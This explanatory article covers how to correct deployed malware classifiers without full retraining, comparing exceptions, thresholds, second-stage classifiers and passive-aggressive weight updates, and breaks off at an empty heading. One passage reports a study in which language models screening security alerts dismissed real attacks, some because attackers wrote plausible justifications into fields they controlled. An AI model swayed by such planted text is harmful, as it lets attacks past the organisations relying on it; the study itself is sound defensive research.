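# Correcting a Deployed Classifier Without Waiting for Full Retraining: Methods, Tests and Risks

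## Errors that appear after release, and the wait for a new model

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A spam filter separates junk from wanted mail, and a malware detector separates malicious files from harmless ones. Most classifiers learn the distinction from labelled examples. A developer pools examples from many sources, trains one model on them and ships it to everyone. The result is a shared model, which research papers usually call a "global model".

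A shared model can perform well on average and still keep making the same serious mistake at one company or on one kind of document. The usual remedy is to wait for the developer to train and release a new version. The alternative is a local correction, which fixes particular errors after release without retraining the shared model on all its data. Repeated errors of this kind are well documented in malware detection. They also affect safety classifiers, the smaller models that screen requests to a large AI model or its outputs for misuse. Anthropic corrected some of its safety classifiers in 2026, after release.

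### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A malware detector computes a score f(x) for each file x, often between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the file resembles known malware. The developer chooses a threshold τ, and the product flags every file for which f(x) ≥ τ.

The detector's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious files that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless files that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so the detector gives fewer false alarms but misses more malware. Developers commonly choose a target FPR, such as 0.1%, and set the threshold to meet it on test data.

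Researchers compare detectors by plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, a detector can keep an excellent AUC while the threshold in use produces far more false alarms than planned.

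Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, published a benchmark of more than 3.2 million files and trained a standard decision-tree model on it, without tuning. The model had an AUC of 0.9949 and caught 94.48% of malicious files at an FPR of 1%. Many uses need an FPR below 0.1%, as the same paper notes, because false alarms add up across many machines. Saxe and Berlin (2015), in *Deep Neural Network Based Malware Detection Using Two Dimensional Binary Program Features*, found that a customer's machine ran about five previously unseen programs a day. For every 1,000 machines, that means about five false alarms a day at an FPR of 0.1% and fifty at 1%.

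Malware is also rare among the files that a detector scans. If one new file in 1,000 is malicious, a detector with an FPR of 0.1% raises 999 false alarms per million files and at most 1,000 true ones. Axelsson described this problem, the base-rate fallacy, two decades ago, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still lists it among the main causes of alert fatigue. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from one security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and 0.01% of them corresponded to real attacks.

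### A good average and a bad site

Suppose a vendor has 100 customers, each of which handles 10,000 harmless files a day. The detector raises 5 false alarms a day at each of 99 customers and 505 at the last one. The total is 99 × 5 + 505 = 1,000 false alarms on a million harmless files, an overall FPR of 0.1%, which is exactly the target. The last customer's FPR is 5.05%, about a hundred times the 0.05% at the others, but a vendor that monitors only the overall rate has no reason to act.

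Raff, Filar and Holt (2020), in *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives*, describe this pattern in commercial products. A vendor can truthfully advertise a detector as 99.9% effective on data from all sources, while a customer with unusual files gets many false alarms. The problem also occurs outside security. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named it hidden stratification, and *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates it with a medical imaging model that has high overall accuracy but consistently misses one rare, aggressive cancer.

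Sites differ mainly because their software differs. In the slides for their talk, Raff and colleagues point to proprietary programs and custom in-house tools, which are unlikely to appear in the vendor's training data. Saxe and Berlin had earlier found that the top false positives at the security company Invincea included unusual tools belonging to the firm's own product developers. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) examines a detector that sends suspicious files to a sandbox, an isolated environment for running them safely. The detector sent 0.09% of harmless files built with familiar toolchains (the compilers and build programs that produce software), but 29.9% of those built with a toolchain absent from its training data. A company that builds its own software with an uncommon compiler could easily have far more of its harmless files treated as suspicious than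 other customers do.

Time has a similar but smaller effect. The same paper trained a model on three months of files, set a threshold for an FPR of 0.1%, and tested it on the later months of a 14-month collection. The AUC never dropped below 0.9986, but the actual FPR was 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another.

Missed malware also varies by site. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, studied detectors that judge a program by what it does when it runs. In sandboxes, such detectors catch about 95% of malware at an FPR of 1%. On customers' machines, detectors trained on sandbox recordings caught about 17%, and those trained on recordings from real machines caught about 49%. One cause is that the same malicious program often behaves so differently on two machines that the recordings have little in common.

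One response is to give each site its own threshold, which works where sites differ only in how many false alarms they can tolerate. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports on a single detector of malicious Python packages in two settings. For PyPI, the public repository where most Python packages appear, the researchers set the detector to a false positive rate of 0.1%. For a large software company that used 584 packages, they allowed 10%. This produced 1.24 false alarms a day at the company, which would take an engineer a few minutes to handle.

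Raising the threshold does not help when the detector gives harmless files very high scores. Raff and colleagues studied 58 harmless Microsoft Office documents containing macros (small embedded programs), most of them produced by two commercial financial tools that customers considered critical. Successive versions of a production detector kept flagging these documents, which makes them hard false positives. Some scored close to 100%, so a threshold high enough to clear them all would have let through nearly every malicious file. The production model flagged all 58, even though its FPR on a large general test set was only 0.093%.

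### The retraining cycle

Vendors' standard way to correct such errors is to retrain the model. Raff and colleagues describe a cycle in which the vendor collects data, extracts features from the files, trains a model, validates it internally, ideally tries it on a limited group of customers, and releases it. The vendor then waits for reports of false positives and starts again. Malware changes constantly, so vendors would need to retrain even without false positives. *Trident* (2026) calls periodic retraining the predominant technique against this drift. Experts label a selection of new samples, add them to the training set, and train the classifier again from scratch.

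According to the 2020 slides, false positives come in bursts regardless of the model update schedule, after software updates and around "Patch Tuesday", the day each month when Microsoft publishes its fixes. If a customer installs a new release of an accounting package the day after a model update and the classifier wrongly flags it, the customer may have to wait a full cycle for the next model.

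In 2020, most corporate vendors updated their models about once a quarter, according to Raff and colleagues, and a customer who reported a false positive could wait weeks to months for a corrected model. Updates have since become more frequent, though less so for models than for the components around them. Elastic, where Filar worked in 2020, now updates its models for Windows and Mac programs monthly and releases lists of exceptions for known false positives roughly daily from Monday to Thursday, according to an undated answer on its forum, *How often does Elastic Defend integration auto update signatures*. At CrowdStrike, the models that run on customers' machines change only with a new release of the sensor, the software installed on each machine, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Normal-track releases come about ten times a year, according to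 Mount Holyoke College's *Understand Crowdstrike Falcon Sensor updates*, and customers may choose to stay one or two versions behind.

Before Sophos releases a new model, it runs the candidate silently beside the live one. Reed (2024), in *Content updates and product architecture*, says that a candidate may be retrained several times in this mode, and that Sophos then releases model updates over several weeks, more slowly than other content, because they contain executable code. Other kinds of update are more frequent. Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* describes updating detection logic several times a day and mitigating some problems through the cloud in minutes. Broadcom's *How frequently are Protection Contents(AV, IPS, SONAR, and Insight) released* says that Symantec's antivirus definitions come out up to three times a day. A vendor can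 therefore usually suppress one known false alarm within a day or so, while the model that produced it stays in place for a month or more.

In an August 2026 thread on Elastic's forum, *False Positive*, jedikeeper (2026) complained that a software publisher's customers refused to install a program because Elastic's detector flagged it. A staff member passed the case to the malware team, which found the file harmless, marked it so, and said the correction would be included in the model's next training, the following month. The staff member then noticed that the report concerned an earlier version of the program. The latest version still triggered the detector. New versions also cause problems for exception lists, which usually identify a file by its hash, a fingerprint computed from the contents that changes whenever the file does. This is tolerable for programs that are rarely updated, but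 an Office document gets a new hash every time somebody edits and saves it.

### What the wait costs

These errors also take up the attention of the people who handle them. In Lemon's *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (2025), which the security company Rapid7 sponsored, 73% of respondents named false positives as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% a year earlier. The share who met them "very frequently", defined as more than 80% of the time, rose from 13% to 20%. Teams with too many alerts leave some unread. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) describes a survey of 250 security professionals by the vendor Prophet Security. On average, they never investigated 28% of alerts, and 60% said that such an alert had later become a material incident. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and the vendors behind them sell to the people surveyed.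 Neither survey separates the errors of trained models from those of hand-written rules.

Some customers go further and switch the detector off. Raff and colleagues say this happened in production with the detector they studied, and it is their main argument for correcting a model immediately, even at some loss of accuracy.

Others hurriedly write their own exceptions, which may be wrong. On 22 March 2023 several security products began to flag the desktop application of 3CX, a maker of business telephone software. Fortinet recounts that many organisations took the alerts for false positives and set exceptions. The alerts were correct, because attackers had compromised the application at its source. 3CX's support team knew that security products were flagging the program and took no action for a week, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious,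 but took no action* (Dissent, 2023). Exceptions also tend to stay in place after the reasons for them have gone. In nine years of revisions to SigmaHQ, a public collection of hand-written detection rules, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran counted 1,642 times that maintainers added exclusions and 304 times that they removed them.

Retraining on misclassified files does not help a customer who cannot send them. The documents that a macro detector wrongly flags may be a company's financial models, for example. Raff and colleagues name data-protection law, proprietary content and the bandwidth needed for wholesale collection as barriers. Such a customer may see no improvement after any number of retraining cycles, unless others report similar files.

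### Two demands on a correction

Raff and colleagues wanted a correction that would work immediately, from one or a few examples, and cover more than the exact file being corrected. They required that the corrected model not diverge and that it keep a meaningful TPR.

Divergence is the growing difference between a locally corrected model and the shared model it came from. The paper measures it against the original shared model, not the previous corrected version, because many small changes could add up to a large difference even if each one looked negligible.

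The condition on TPR rules out a detector that avoids false positives by flagging nothing, but the paper sets no minimum TPR. In their experiment, Raff and colleagues accepted a correctable model that caught about 58% of malicious documents at an FPR of 0.1%, compared with 99.65% for the production model. They argued that weak protection is better than a tool the customer has disabled. That is a good argument for customers who would otherwise disable the tool, but those who would have tolerated the false alarms until the next release are worse off with the correctable model.

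### Three meanings of "local"

A correction can be local to a site, a region of inputs, or a component of a larger system, and it may be local in one of these senses but not in another.

Raff and colleagues propose confining a correction to one site, so that only that customer's copy of the model changes. Other customers keep the shared version, and the vendor then has two models to account for.

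A correction confined to a region of inputs changes the verdicts on a group of similar files and leaves all other verdicts as they were. A vendor could ship such a correction to every customer. The 58 macro documents looked suitable for one because most of them lay close together in the detector's internal representation, at the edge of a larger cluster, but that area also held many malicious files. Editing only one customer's copy does not ensure that the change stays within a small region, because adjusting a few weights can shift the score of every file that customer opens.

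Correcting one component of a detection system can also affect the components that follow it. Kaya and colleagues describe the usual arrangement on a customer's machine. Blocklists and signatures come first, then a model that inspects the file without running it, and finally a model that watches the program run. Each stage handles only the files that earlier stages could not settle, so the last stage receives the hardest cases. When Kaya and colleagues adjusted their test files to reflect this, the true positive rate of the behavioural detectors fell from 95% to about 60%, before accounting for differences between sandboxes and real machines. An engineer who relaxes an early stage to stop a false alarm therefore changes the mix of files that reaches the later stages, which changes their error rates even though those stages were not modified.

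## Deciding whether to correct now and what to change

Some false positives need an exception the same day, while others can wait for next month's model. Sometimes the alert was right and there is nothing to correct. Before changing anything, the customer and the vendor need to know what the file is, how many similar files the detector will flag, what harm waiting would cause, and who could exploit a looser rule.

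### Triage

The first step is to establish the file's true label, because clearing a malicious file, such as the compromised 3CX application, lets the attacker in. VirusTotal, a free service that scans a file with most of the world's antivirus engines, offers a quick check. Raff and colleagues labeled documents malicious if at least five of its engines flagged them, and harmless only if none did and at least a month had passed since submission. An in-house tool that VirusTotal has never scanned needs other evidence, such as confirmation from its developers. Some apparent false alarms are deliberate blocks by the company's own administrators, according to text/plain's *Security Software False Positives* (2026).

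Some labels remain open to dispute. In *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) examined supposedly harmless files that public detection rules had flagged. Some were legitimate Python installers. Others were "grayware" (unwanted but not clearly malicious programs) or files that a few antivirus engines also flagged. A customer who needs such a program may reasonably allow it, but the vendor has less reason to clear it for everyone.

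For false positives in Defender for Endpoint, its security product for company machines, Microsoft recommends that customers classify the alert, suppress it if the file is known, and check what the product has already done to the file, such as quarantining it. The customer then submits the file for analysis and creates an exception only if necessary. Microsoft scans submissions immediately, and its analysts review them afterwards. On another page, Microsoft calls submission the "solution" and an exception the ["work-around"](Microsoft).

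The next step is to find out whether the error is an isolated case or one of a family. An analyst can search recent alerts for files from the same program, publisher or compiler, and run the detector on other harmless files of the same origin. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* shows how large such a family can be. It tested MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, on an unfamiliar toolchain, and MalConv gave 18% of the harmless programs scores above 0.999. A decision-tree model that used structural features of the same files still ranked them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9996. MalConv had learned to recognise compilers, so new programs from that toolchain were likely to cause more false alarms, and clearing files one at a time would not have prevented them.

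The harm from waiting depends heavily on whether the error affects a single file or a whole family. For a single file, the vendor typically issues a signature update, which usually installs automatically, according to text/plain. A correction for a family may have to wait for the next model. The customer in the earlier example, with 505 false alarms a day, would get 15,150 in 30 days, or about 250 hours of work at one minute each. Suppose the customer also receives ten malicious files a day, and a correction would lower the TPR by five percentage points. The detector would then miss about 15 more malicious files that month. If other defences would probably stop those files, the correction is worth making. If one of the files could shut down the company, it may be better to spend the 250 hours on false alarms.

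Finally, whoever makes the correction has to consider how an attacker could exploit it. An exception for a folder is easier to exploit than one for a file's hash, because the attacker only has to save a file in the folder, whereas creating a different file with the same hash is infeasible with a modern hash function. Some exceptions also switch off more than the customer intended. In Defender, excluding a process also stops the product from inspecting that process's network traffic, and a "global" exclusion on Linux applies to behaviour monitoring as well as file scanning. Microsoft warns that any exclusion creates "a protection gap" and advises finding the root cause first.

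### Exceptions for a file, a signer or a folder

The least invasive correction is an exception for one file hash. It takes effect as soon as it reaches the machine, needs only the file or its hash, and leaves every other verdict unchanged. If the file is actually malicious, the exception lets that one file through. An administrator can delete the exception, but this doesn't undo anything a malicious program has already done.

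Hash exceptions work well for programs that rarely change. DHS NCCIC's *Guidelines for Application Whitelisting in Industrial Control Systems* recommends a stricter version, in which a machine runs only approved programs, and names database servers and operator screens in industrial plants as ideal candidates because they are so static. On other machines, each update adds upkeep. Microsoft's *Understanding the file hash rule condition in AppLocker*, about a Windows tool that controls which programs may run, tells administrators to update hash rules by hand whenever the file changes.

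Maintaining hash exceptions is impractical for Office documents, because every save produces a new hash even when the macro that triggered the false alarm is unchanged. If employees saved each of 58 flagged documents once every working day, administrators would have to add 290 exceptions a week, each after the false alarm it was meant to prevent.

A rule for a trusted signer covers more, because it can allow every program that carries a particular publisher's digital signature, including future versions. Publisher rules are easier to maintain than hash rules and more secure than folder rules, according to Microsoft's *Understanding the publisher rule condition in AppLocker*. The publisher can be the company's own IT department. For an in-house program that its developers sign and update periodically, Microsoft suggests allowing the certificate or the file.

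The same breadth makes signer rules riskier. If attackers compromise a publisher and its release process signs their code, the rule lets that code through, and deleting the rule does not remove the code from machines it has already reached. Signer rules also do little for documents that many employees create and edit. Raff and colleagues call both hashes and signers suboptimal for such files.

A simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* illustrates the combined effect of many exceptions. Hand-written rules for a large company's logs raised 4,310 false alarms a day and caught 69% of attacks. The researchers then suppressed rules for the people, devices and services on which they had fired during normal activity, much as a security team would. False alarms fell to 62 a day, and the share of attacks caught fell to 60%. Most teams would accept that trade-off, but reviewing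 the exceptions one by one would not reveal the drop in attacks caught.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold can clear many false alarms without identifying what the files have in common. It works when the harmless files score just above the old threshold and few malicious files score in the same range. To clear a whole group, the new threshold τ′ must be higher than the highest score in the group. The loss is the share of malicious files that fall between the two thresholds:

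TPR lost = P(τ ≤ f(x) < τ′ | x is malicious)

One harmless file with an extreme score can therefore determine how much malware is missed when a threshold is set for the whole group, as with the 58 macro documents, whose scores ranged from near 0% to near 100%. The programs from the unfamiliar toolchain posed the same problem. When the researchers set MalConv's threshold to flag no more than 1% of these programs, MalConv caught no malware.

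Even without such extreme cases, lowering the FPR can make a detector miss much more malware. In *Updating Windows Malware Detectors*, Kozak, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) tested a decision-tree detector at three thresholds. It caught 90.9% of ordinary malware at an FPR of 1%, 52.4% at 0.1% and 37.5% at 0.01%.

Computing a new threshold takes seconds, and restoring the old value undoes the change. Collecting enough harmless files is harder. With a target FPR of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 harmless files should produce about ten false alarms, and chance will often move that number by three or more. A threshold that suits one site may fail at another. In the same simulation of company logs, researchers set thresholds on three simulated environments with a limit of ten false alarms a day, then applied them to seven others. The better detection pipelines averaged between 8.7 and 11.0 false alarms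 a day, but each exceeded the limit in two to four of the seven environments.

The threshold also has no effect on alarms from other parts of the product. Ponte and colleagues ran about 2,700 public detection rules before a trained model. The rules alone flagged 0.96% of harmless files in one test set and 0.89% in another. Raising the model's threshold could not bring the whole system's FPR below those rates. To lower it further, engineers would have to find and edit the rules responsible.

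### Adding a second classifier

A vendor can leave a model unchanged and add a second one to recheck some of its results. If the second model rechecks only files that the first labeled harmless, it can catch missed malware but cannot remove false alarms. Removing those requires rechecking the first model's alerts, which may also discard true detections and cannot catch malware that the first model missed.

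*SLIFER* (2024) is a detector that runs several such stages from fastest to slowest and stops as soon as one flags the file as malicious. Correcting a false alarm in an early stage may therefore achieve nothing, because the file then goes to the later stages, and one of them may flag it.

Kozak and colleagues built EXE-scanner, a module that rechecks files the main detector has passed. It targets malware that attackers have altered to evade detection, for example by rewriting unused header bytes or inserting content from harmless programs. The researchers generated 119,411 such files and trained a decision-tree model to tell them from 100,000 harmless ones. They left out unaltered malware, since the main detector should already catch it, and this made the module smaller.

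The usual alternative is adversarial training, which adds altered malware to the detector's training data. The researchers did this by training the existing model further and, separately, by training a new one from scratch. They then counted regressions, meaning malware that the original model had caught and the updated one missed. The test set contained 16,323 malicious files, most of them altered.

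| Detector | Malware caught at 1% FPR (regressions) | At 0.1% FPR | At 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.1% | 52.4% | 32.6% |
| Original model with EXE-scanner | 96.7% (0) | 75.9% (0) | 68.3% (0) |
| Original model, trained further | 97.4% (31) | 65.1% (64) | 38.2% (242) |
| New model, trained from scratch | 97.9% (169) | 86.4% (630) | 31.5% (2,305) |

At an FPR of 0.01%, the new model missed about 43% of the malware that the original had caught. EXE-scanner caused no such regressions because it never sees a file that the main detector has flagged. At an FPR of 1%, the further-trained and new models wrongly flagged 56 and 154 harmless files that the original had passed. EXE-scanner added no false alarms in this test, largely because the original model had already used up the permitted FPR and the researchers had to set EXE-scanner's threshold high enough to add none. At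 an FPR of 0.1%, the new model had 630 regressions but still caught about 1,700 more malicious files in total than the version with EXE-scanner.

Kozak and colleagues also combined the module with ten commercial antivirus engines, and the engines' detection rates for altered malware rose from 76–97% to 89–98%. With a looser threshold, the module caught more altered malware and wrongly flagged four additional harmless files out of 24,202.

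The benefit almost disappeared on newer files. On files first submitted between 2022 and 2024, with the thresholds unchanged, EXE-scanner raised the share of malware caught from 70.75% to 70.87% at the 1% setting, and from 50.5% to 51.2% at the 0.1% setting. It still caused no regressions and no new false alarms. A vendor would evidently have to retrain the module often. Retraining it took 290 seconds in the experiment, compared with 24 seconds for training the original model further and 1,374 for training a new one. When attackers could test their files against MalConv and EXE-scanner together, one evasion tool got about 82% of its files past the pair.

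Later research has not settled how well such modules last. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), to which all four EXE-scanner authors contributed, ranked 30 Windows malware detectors by accuracy, performance over time, resistance to evasion and speed, and a decision-tree model came first. The benchmark covers only stand-alone detectors and does not count regressions (also called negative flips), so it cannot show whether a chained module would have done better. Other researchers have tried to reduce regressions during training, as in *Robustness Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*.

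To reduce false alarms, the second model has to recheck alerts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested language models in this role in a simulated company. They cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to about three, but they also dismissed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected. Attackers could get more attacks dismissed by writing plausible explanations into fields they controlled, such as a claim that a debugging tool was authorised for an urgent repair. With up to eight attempts per attack, they got the weaker model to dismiss 56% of the attacks it had not already dismissed without such explanations.

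Restricting which alerts the second model could dismiss helped. In the study's final design, the most serious alerts went straight to analysts, and the language model could dismiss others only when it reported high confidence. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. The dismissals lost no detected attacks in the first three simulations but lost four in three new ones. For malware detectors, Raff and colleagues suggest a less drastic approach in which the vendor runs the shared model and a locally corrected one together. When the two disagree, the product raises a lower-priority alert instead of none, so an analyst can still find the malware if the corrected model is wrong.

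A vendor can undo any of these arrangements by disconnecting the second model, which leaves the first exactly as it was.

### Changing the model itself

Some families of errors, such as the macro documents, share no hash or signer and have scores too high for a new threshold to fix. For these, engineers can change the weights of the network's final layer. A passive-aggressive update makes the smallest change that corrects one example, so it can take effect immediately and may also fix similar files. It can also change the score of any other file. Engineers can undo the update by restoring the old weights. The method needs a model with a linear final layer. Decision trees, which many malware detectors use, are harder to correct because existing update methods need several examples to change a prediction.

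A new final layer cannot separate two files that the earlier layers represent in the same way. In that case, engineers have to edit those earlier layers, where a change can affect many unrelated inputs. They need examples of the error, examples of verdicts that must stay the same, and a saved copy of the old network in case the edit fails.

Full retraining changes the whole classifier at once and can use what the vendor has learned from all its customers. Computing time is often a small part of the wait. Kozak and colleagues, for example, trained their new model from scratch in 23 minutes on a powerful workstation. If the new version fails, the vendor can return to the previous one, but doing so also brings back the old errors.

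### The options compared

| Option | What it fixes | Speed | Data needed | What it can break | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for one hash | One exact file | Immediate once delivered | The file or its hash | Lets the file through if the label was wrong | Delete the entry |
| Rule for a signer or folder | All files with that signature or in that folder | Immediate once delivered | The certificate or folder path | Lets through malware that fits the rule | Delete the rule and scan what it let in |
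| Higher threshold | False alarms just above the old threshold | Seconds, once test files are available | Thousands of harmless files, plus malware to measure the loss | Misses malware with similar scores | Restore the old value |
| Second classifier for files judged harmless | Missed malware | Minutes to train, plus testing | Missed malware and many harmless files | Adds false alarms | Disconnect it |
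| Second classifier for alerts | False alarms | Depends on training and testing | Labelled alerts, including real attacks | Discards true detections | Disconnect it |
| New final-layer weights | The reported file and often similar ones | Immediate | One labelled file, plus a test set | Can lower the TPR across all files | Restore the old weights |
| Edits deeper in the network | Errors that the final layer cannot separate | Slower, because of wider testing | Errors and examples that must not change | Can change unrelated verdicts | Restore the old network |
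| Full retraining | Errors that the new training data covers, for all customers | Often weeks to months | The full training set and new examples | Can miss malware that the old model caught | Return to the previous version |

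## The smallest change to the final layer, and what it did in a malware detector

Raff and colleagues changed the weights of a detector's final layer to correct its errors on the 58 macro documents. In a neural network, the earlier layers turn a file into a list of numbers called a feature vector, x. The final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the file's score, written w·x. When the score is wrong, a short formula gives the smallest change to the weights w that corrects it.

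### Deriving the update

Crammer, Dekel and colleagues (2006), in *Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms*, derived the formula for online learning, in which a model receives one example at a time and may adjust its weights after each. Every example has a label y. For a malware detector, y is +1 for a malicious file and −1 for a harmless one, and the detector flags a file when its score is above 0. The product y(w·x), called the margin, is positive whenever the verdict is right. Crammer and colleagues require a margin of at least 1, so that a file does not end up barely on the right side, and measure any shortfall with the hinge loss:

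ℓ = max(0, 1 − y(w·x))

If the loss is zero, the algorithm leaves the weights alone, which is the "passive" part. Otherwise it changes them as much as necessary to bring the loss on this example to zero, which is the "aggressive" part. Many sets of weights would do that. The algorithm picks the set w′ closest to the old one, because the old weights contain what the model learned from earlier examples:

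minimise ½|w′ − w|² subject to y(w′·x) ≥ 1

The standard way to solve such a problem is to add the condition to the quantity being minimised, multiplied by an unknown t ≥ 0:

L = ½|w′ − w|² + t(1 − y(w′·x))

Setting the derivative with respect to w′ to zero gives

w′ = w + t·y·x

Substituting this back into L leaves −½t²|x|² + t(1 − y(w·x)). This expression is largest at

t = (1 − y(w·x)) / |x|²

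The weights therefore move only along x, because any perpendicular movement would take them further from their old values without changing the file's score. The calculation needs no other training data and takes negligible time, since it involves only a few operations per feature.

This equation is a safer starting point for an implementation than the pseudocode in the 2020 malware paper, which appears to omit the old weights w from the update. Copying that pseudocode literally would throw away the trained final layer.

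### A worked example

Suppose a detector has three features and the weights w = (1, 0.5, 0.5). A customer reports a false alarm on a harmless file with the feature vector x = (1, 2, 2). The file's score is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Since y = −1, the loss is 1 + 3 = 4. The squared length of x is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, so t = 4/9 and

w′ = (1, 0.5, 0.5) − 4/9 × (1, 2, 2) ≈ (0.56, −0.39, −0.39)

The file now scores exactly −1, and the detector no longer flags it. The new weights also apply to every other file. For a file with the feature vector z, the score becomes

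w′·z = w·z + t·y·(x·z)

The change depends on x·z, which is large when the two files are strong in the same features.

| File | True label | Old score | x·z | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 2), the reported file | Harmless | 3 | 9 | −1 | Cleared |
| (1, 2, 1.5) | Harmless | 2.75 | 8 | −0.81 | Cleared without a report |
| (2, 0, 1) | Malicious | 2.5 | 4 | 0.72 | Still caught |
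| (0.5, 1, 0.5) | Malicious | 1.25 | 3.5 | −0.31 | Missed |
| (2, −1, 0) | Malicious | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Unchanged |

The second file shows the advantage over a hash exception, because correcting one reported file also cleared a similar one. The fourth shows the drawback of a formula that minimises the change in the weights rather than the number of verdicts that change, and that uses no information about malicious files. If many malicious files score just above the threshold, a small change in the weights can let a large number of them through.

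Many networks replace negative feature values with zero before the final layer. In such a network, the dot product x·z of two files' feature vectors is never negative, so correcting a false positive can lower another file's score but never raise it. At a fixed threshold, the correction therefore cannot increase the FPR or the TPR, but it can reduce either one.

The required margin also affects how many other verdicts a correction changes. With a margin of 0.1 instead of 1, t would be about 0.34. The reported file would score −0.1, and the detector would still catch the fourth file, with a score of 0.04. But the similar harmless file would score about −0.01, so a slightly different version of it could set off the alarm again. Crammer and colleagues call their choice of 1 "rather arbitrary". That is true of the basic algorithm when a model starts with all its weights at zero, because a larger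 margin only scales up all the weights and scores together. In a detector that a vendor has already trained, the scores have a fixed scale, so the choice of margin can change verdicts.

An engineer who has a copy of the missed malware can add it as a further condition. The smallest change that gives the reported file a score of −1 and the fourth file a score of +1 produces the weights (1.6, 1.7, −3). The weights move 3.75 units, compared with 1.33 for the single correction, because the two feature vectors point in nearly the same direction. The detector then catches the first two malicious files in the table, but it flags the similar harmless file again, with a score of 0.5. Correcting the two files one after the other works less well, because if the engineer fixes the malware second, using the single-example formula, the reported file's score rises from −1 to 2.05 and the false alarm returns.

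### Why the researchers removed the cap

The basic update can do considerable harm if the label is wrong. Crammer and colleagues warn that one mislabelled example can push the weights far in the wrong direction and cause several later mistakes. They therefore offer two gentler versions, with a constant C that limits how aggressive the update can be:

PA-I: t = min(C, ℓ/|x|²)

PA-II: t = ℓ / (|x|² + 1/(2C))

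In the worked example, with C = 0.1, PA-I lowers the reported file's score only from 3 to 2.1 and PA-II lowers it to 0.43, so the detector would still flag the file in both cases. Under PA-I, the customer would have to report the same file four times before the alarm stopped. By then the malicious file (0.5, 1, 0.5) would score −0.15, so the detector would miss it anyway.

The cap is more useful when a model learns from a long series of examples. Crammer and colleagues tested this with 4,000 artificial examples at a time, each with two features, and flipped up to 30% of the labels. All three versions made a similar number of mistakes when there was little noise, but the versions with a cap did better when there was a lot. In another test with 10,000 examples and 2% of the labels wrong, a C of 100 reduced errors much faster than a C of 0.001 but led to a higher error rate later. The researchers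 advise a small C when the data is noisy.

A model that will see thousands more examples can correct an error gradually, but a customer who reports one false positive needs the first update to work. Raff and colleagues required one update to fully correct every error, so they removed C. Without C, a mistaken report also has its full effect on the model, and they relied on a separate estimate of the damage to catch such reports.

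### The experiment with macro documents

Raff and colleagues used 1,101,407 Microsoft Office documents containing macros, of which 651,872 were harmless and 449,535 malicious. They trained their models on a random 80% and kept 20% for testing, with the same proportion of malicious documents in each part.

The adaptable model used MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes, to turn each input into a feature vector, which a linear final layer then scored. Customers could change only that final layer. The researchers compared the idea to dragging a message from one folder to another in Gmail. An employee who knew the company's files would mark a document as harmless, and the model would update immediately. The company would not need to send the document outside or involve a data scientist.

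To test this, the researchers gave the model the 58 documents one at a time. Whenever it flagged one, they counted an error and applied the passive-aggressive update before giving it the next. They repeated this with 200 random orders. On average, the model made 2.51 errors per run, so it correctly passed about 55 of the 58 documents when it reached them. In the best runs, a single update prevented all the remaining errors.

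The production model, which the researchers left fixed throughout, made 58 errors on the same documents. It was a set of boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects some of the mistakes of the trees before it. Dividing 58 by 2.51 gives about 23, which the researchers describe in the slides for their talk as a 23-fold drop in the FPR. This figure applies only to these 58 documents. On the general test set, the researchers measured a roughly 73-fold drop.

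The researchers chose the 58 documents because the production model kept getting them wrong, so the comparison with that model is also biased toward the new method. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, is a fairer comparison. It made about 15 errors per run on the same MalConv features, roughly six times as many as the passive-aggressive update.

For a single example and a linear final layer, gradient descent without additional penalties also moves the weights along x. The passive-aggressive formula calculates the right distance for each file, whereas gradient descent uses a learning rate that the developer sets in advance, so one step may be too short to correct the error. In the worked example, a gradient step on the hinge loss with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the score to 2.1, and it takes four steps to clear the file. A higher rate would work faster here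 but might overshoot on other files.

A theorem by Crammer and colleagues helps explain why so few updates were enough. Suppose some set of weights u classifies every example in a series correctly with a margin of at least 1, and no feature vector in the series is longer than R. A model that starts with all its weights at zero will then make at most R²|u|² mistakes, however long the series is. The same proof gives a limit of R²|u − w|² for a model that starts with trained weights w. If weights close to the old ones would clear all 58 documents, the model will therefore find suitable weights after a few corrections. Such weights plausibly existed here, since most of the documents lay close together in the detector's internal representation. However, the theorem covers only the documents in the series and does not limit how much malware the corrected model will miss.

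### Other methods the researchers tried

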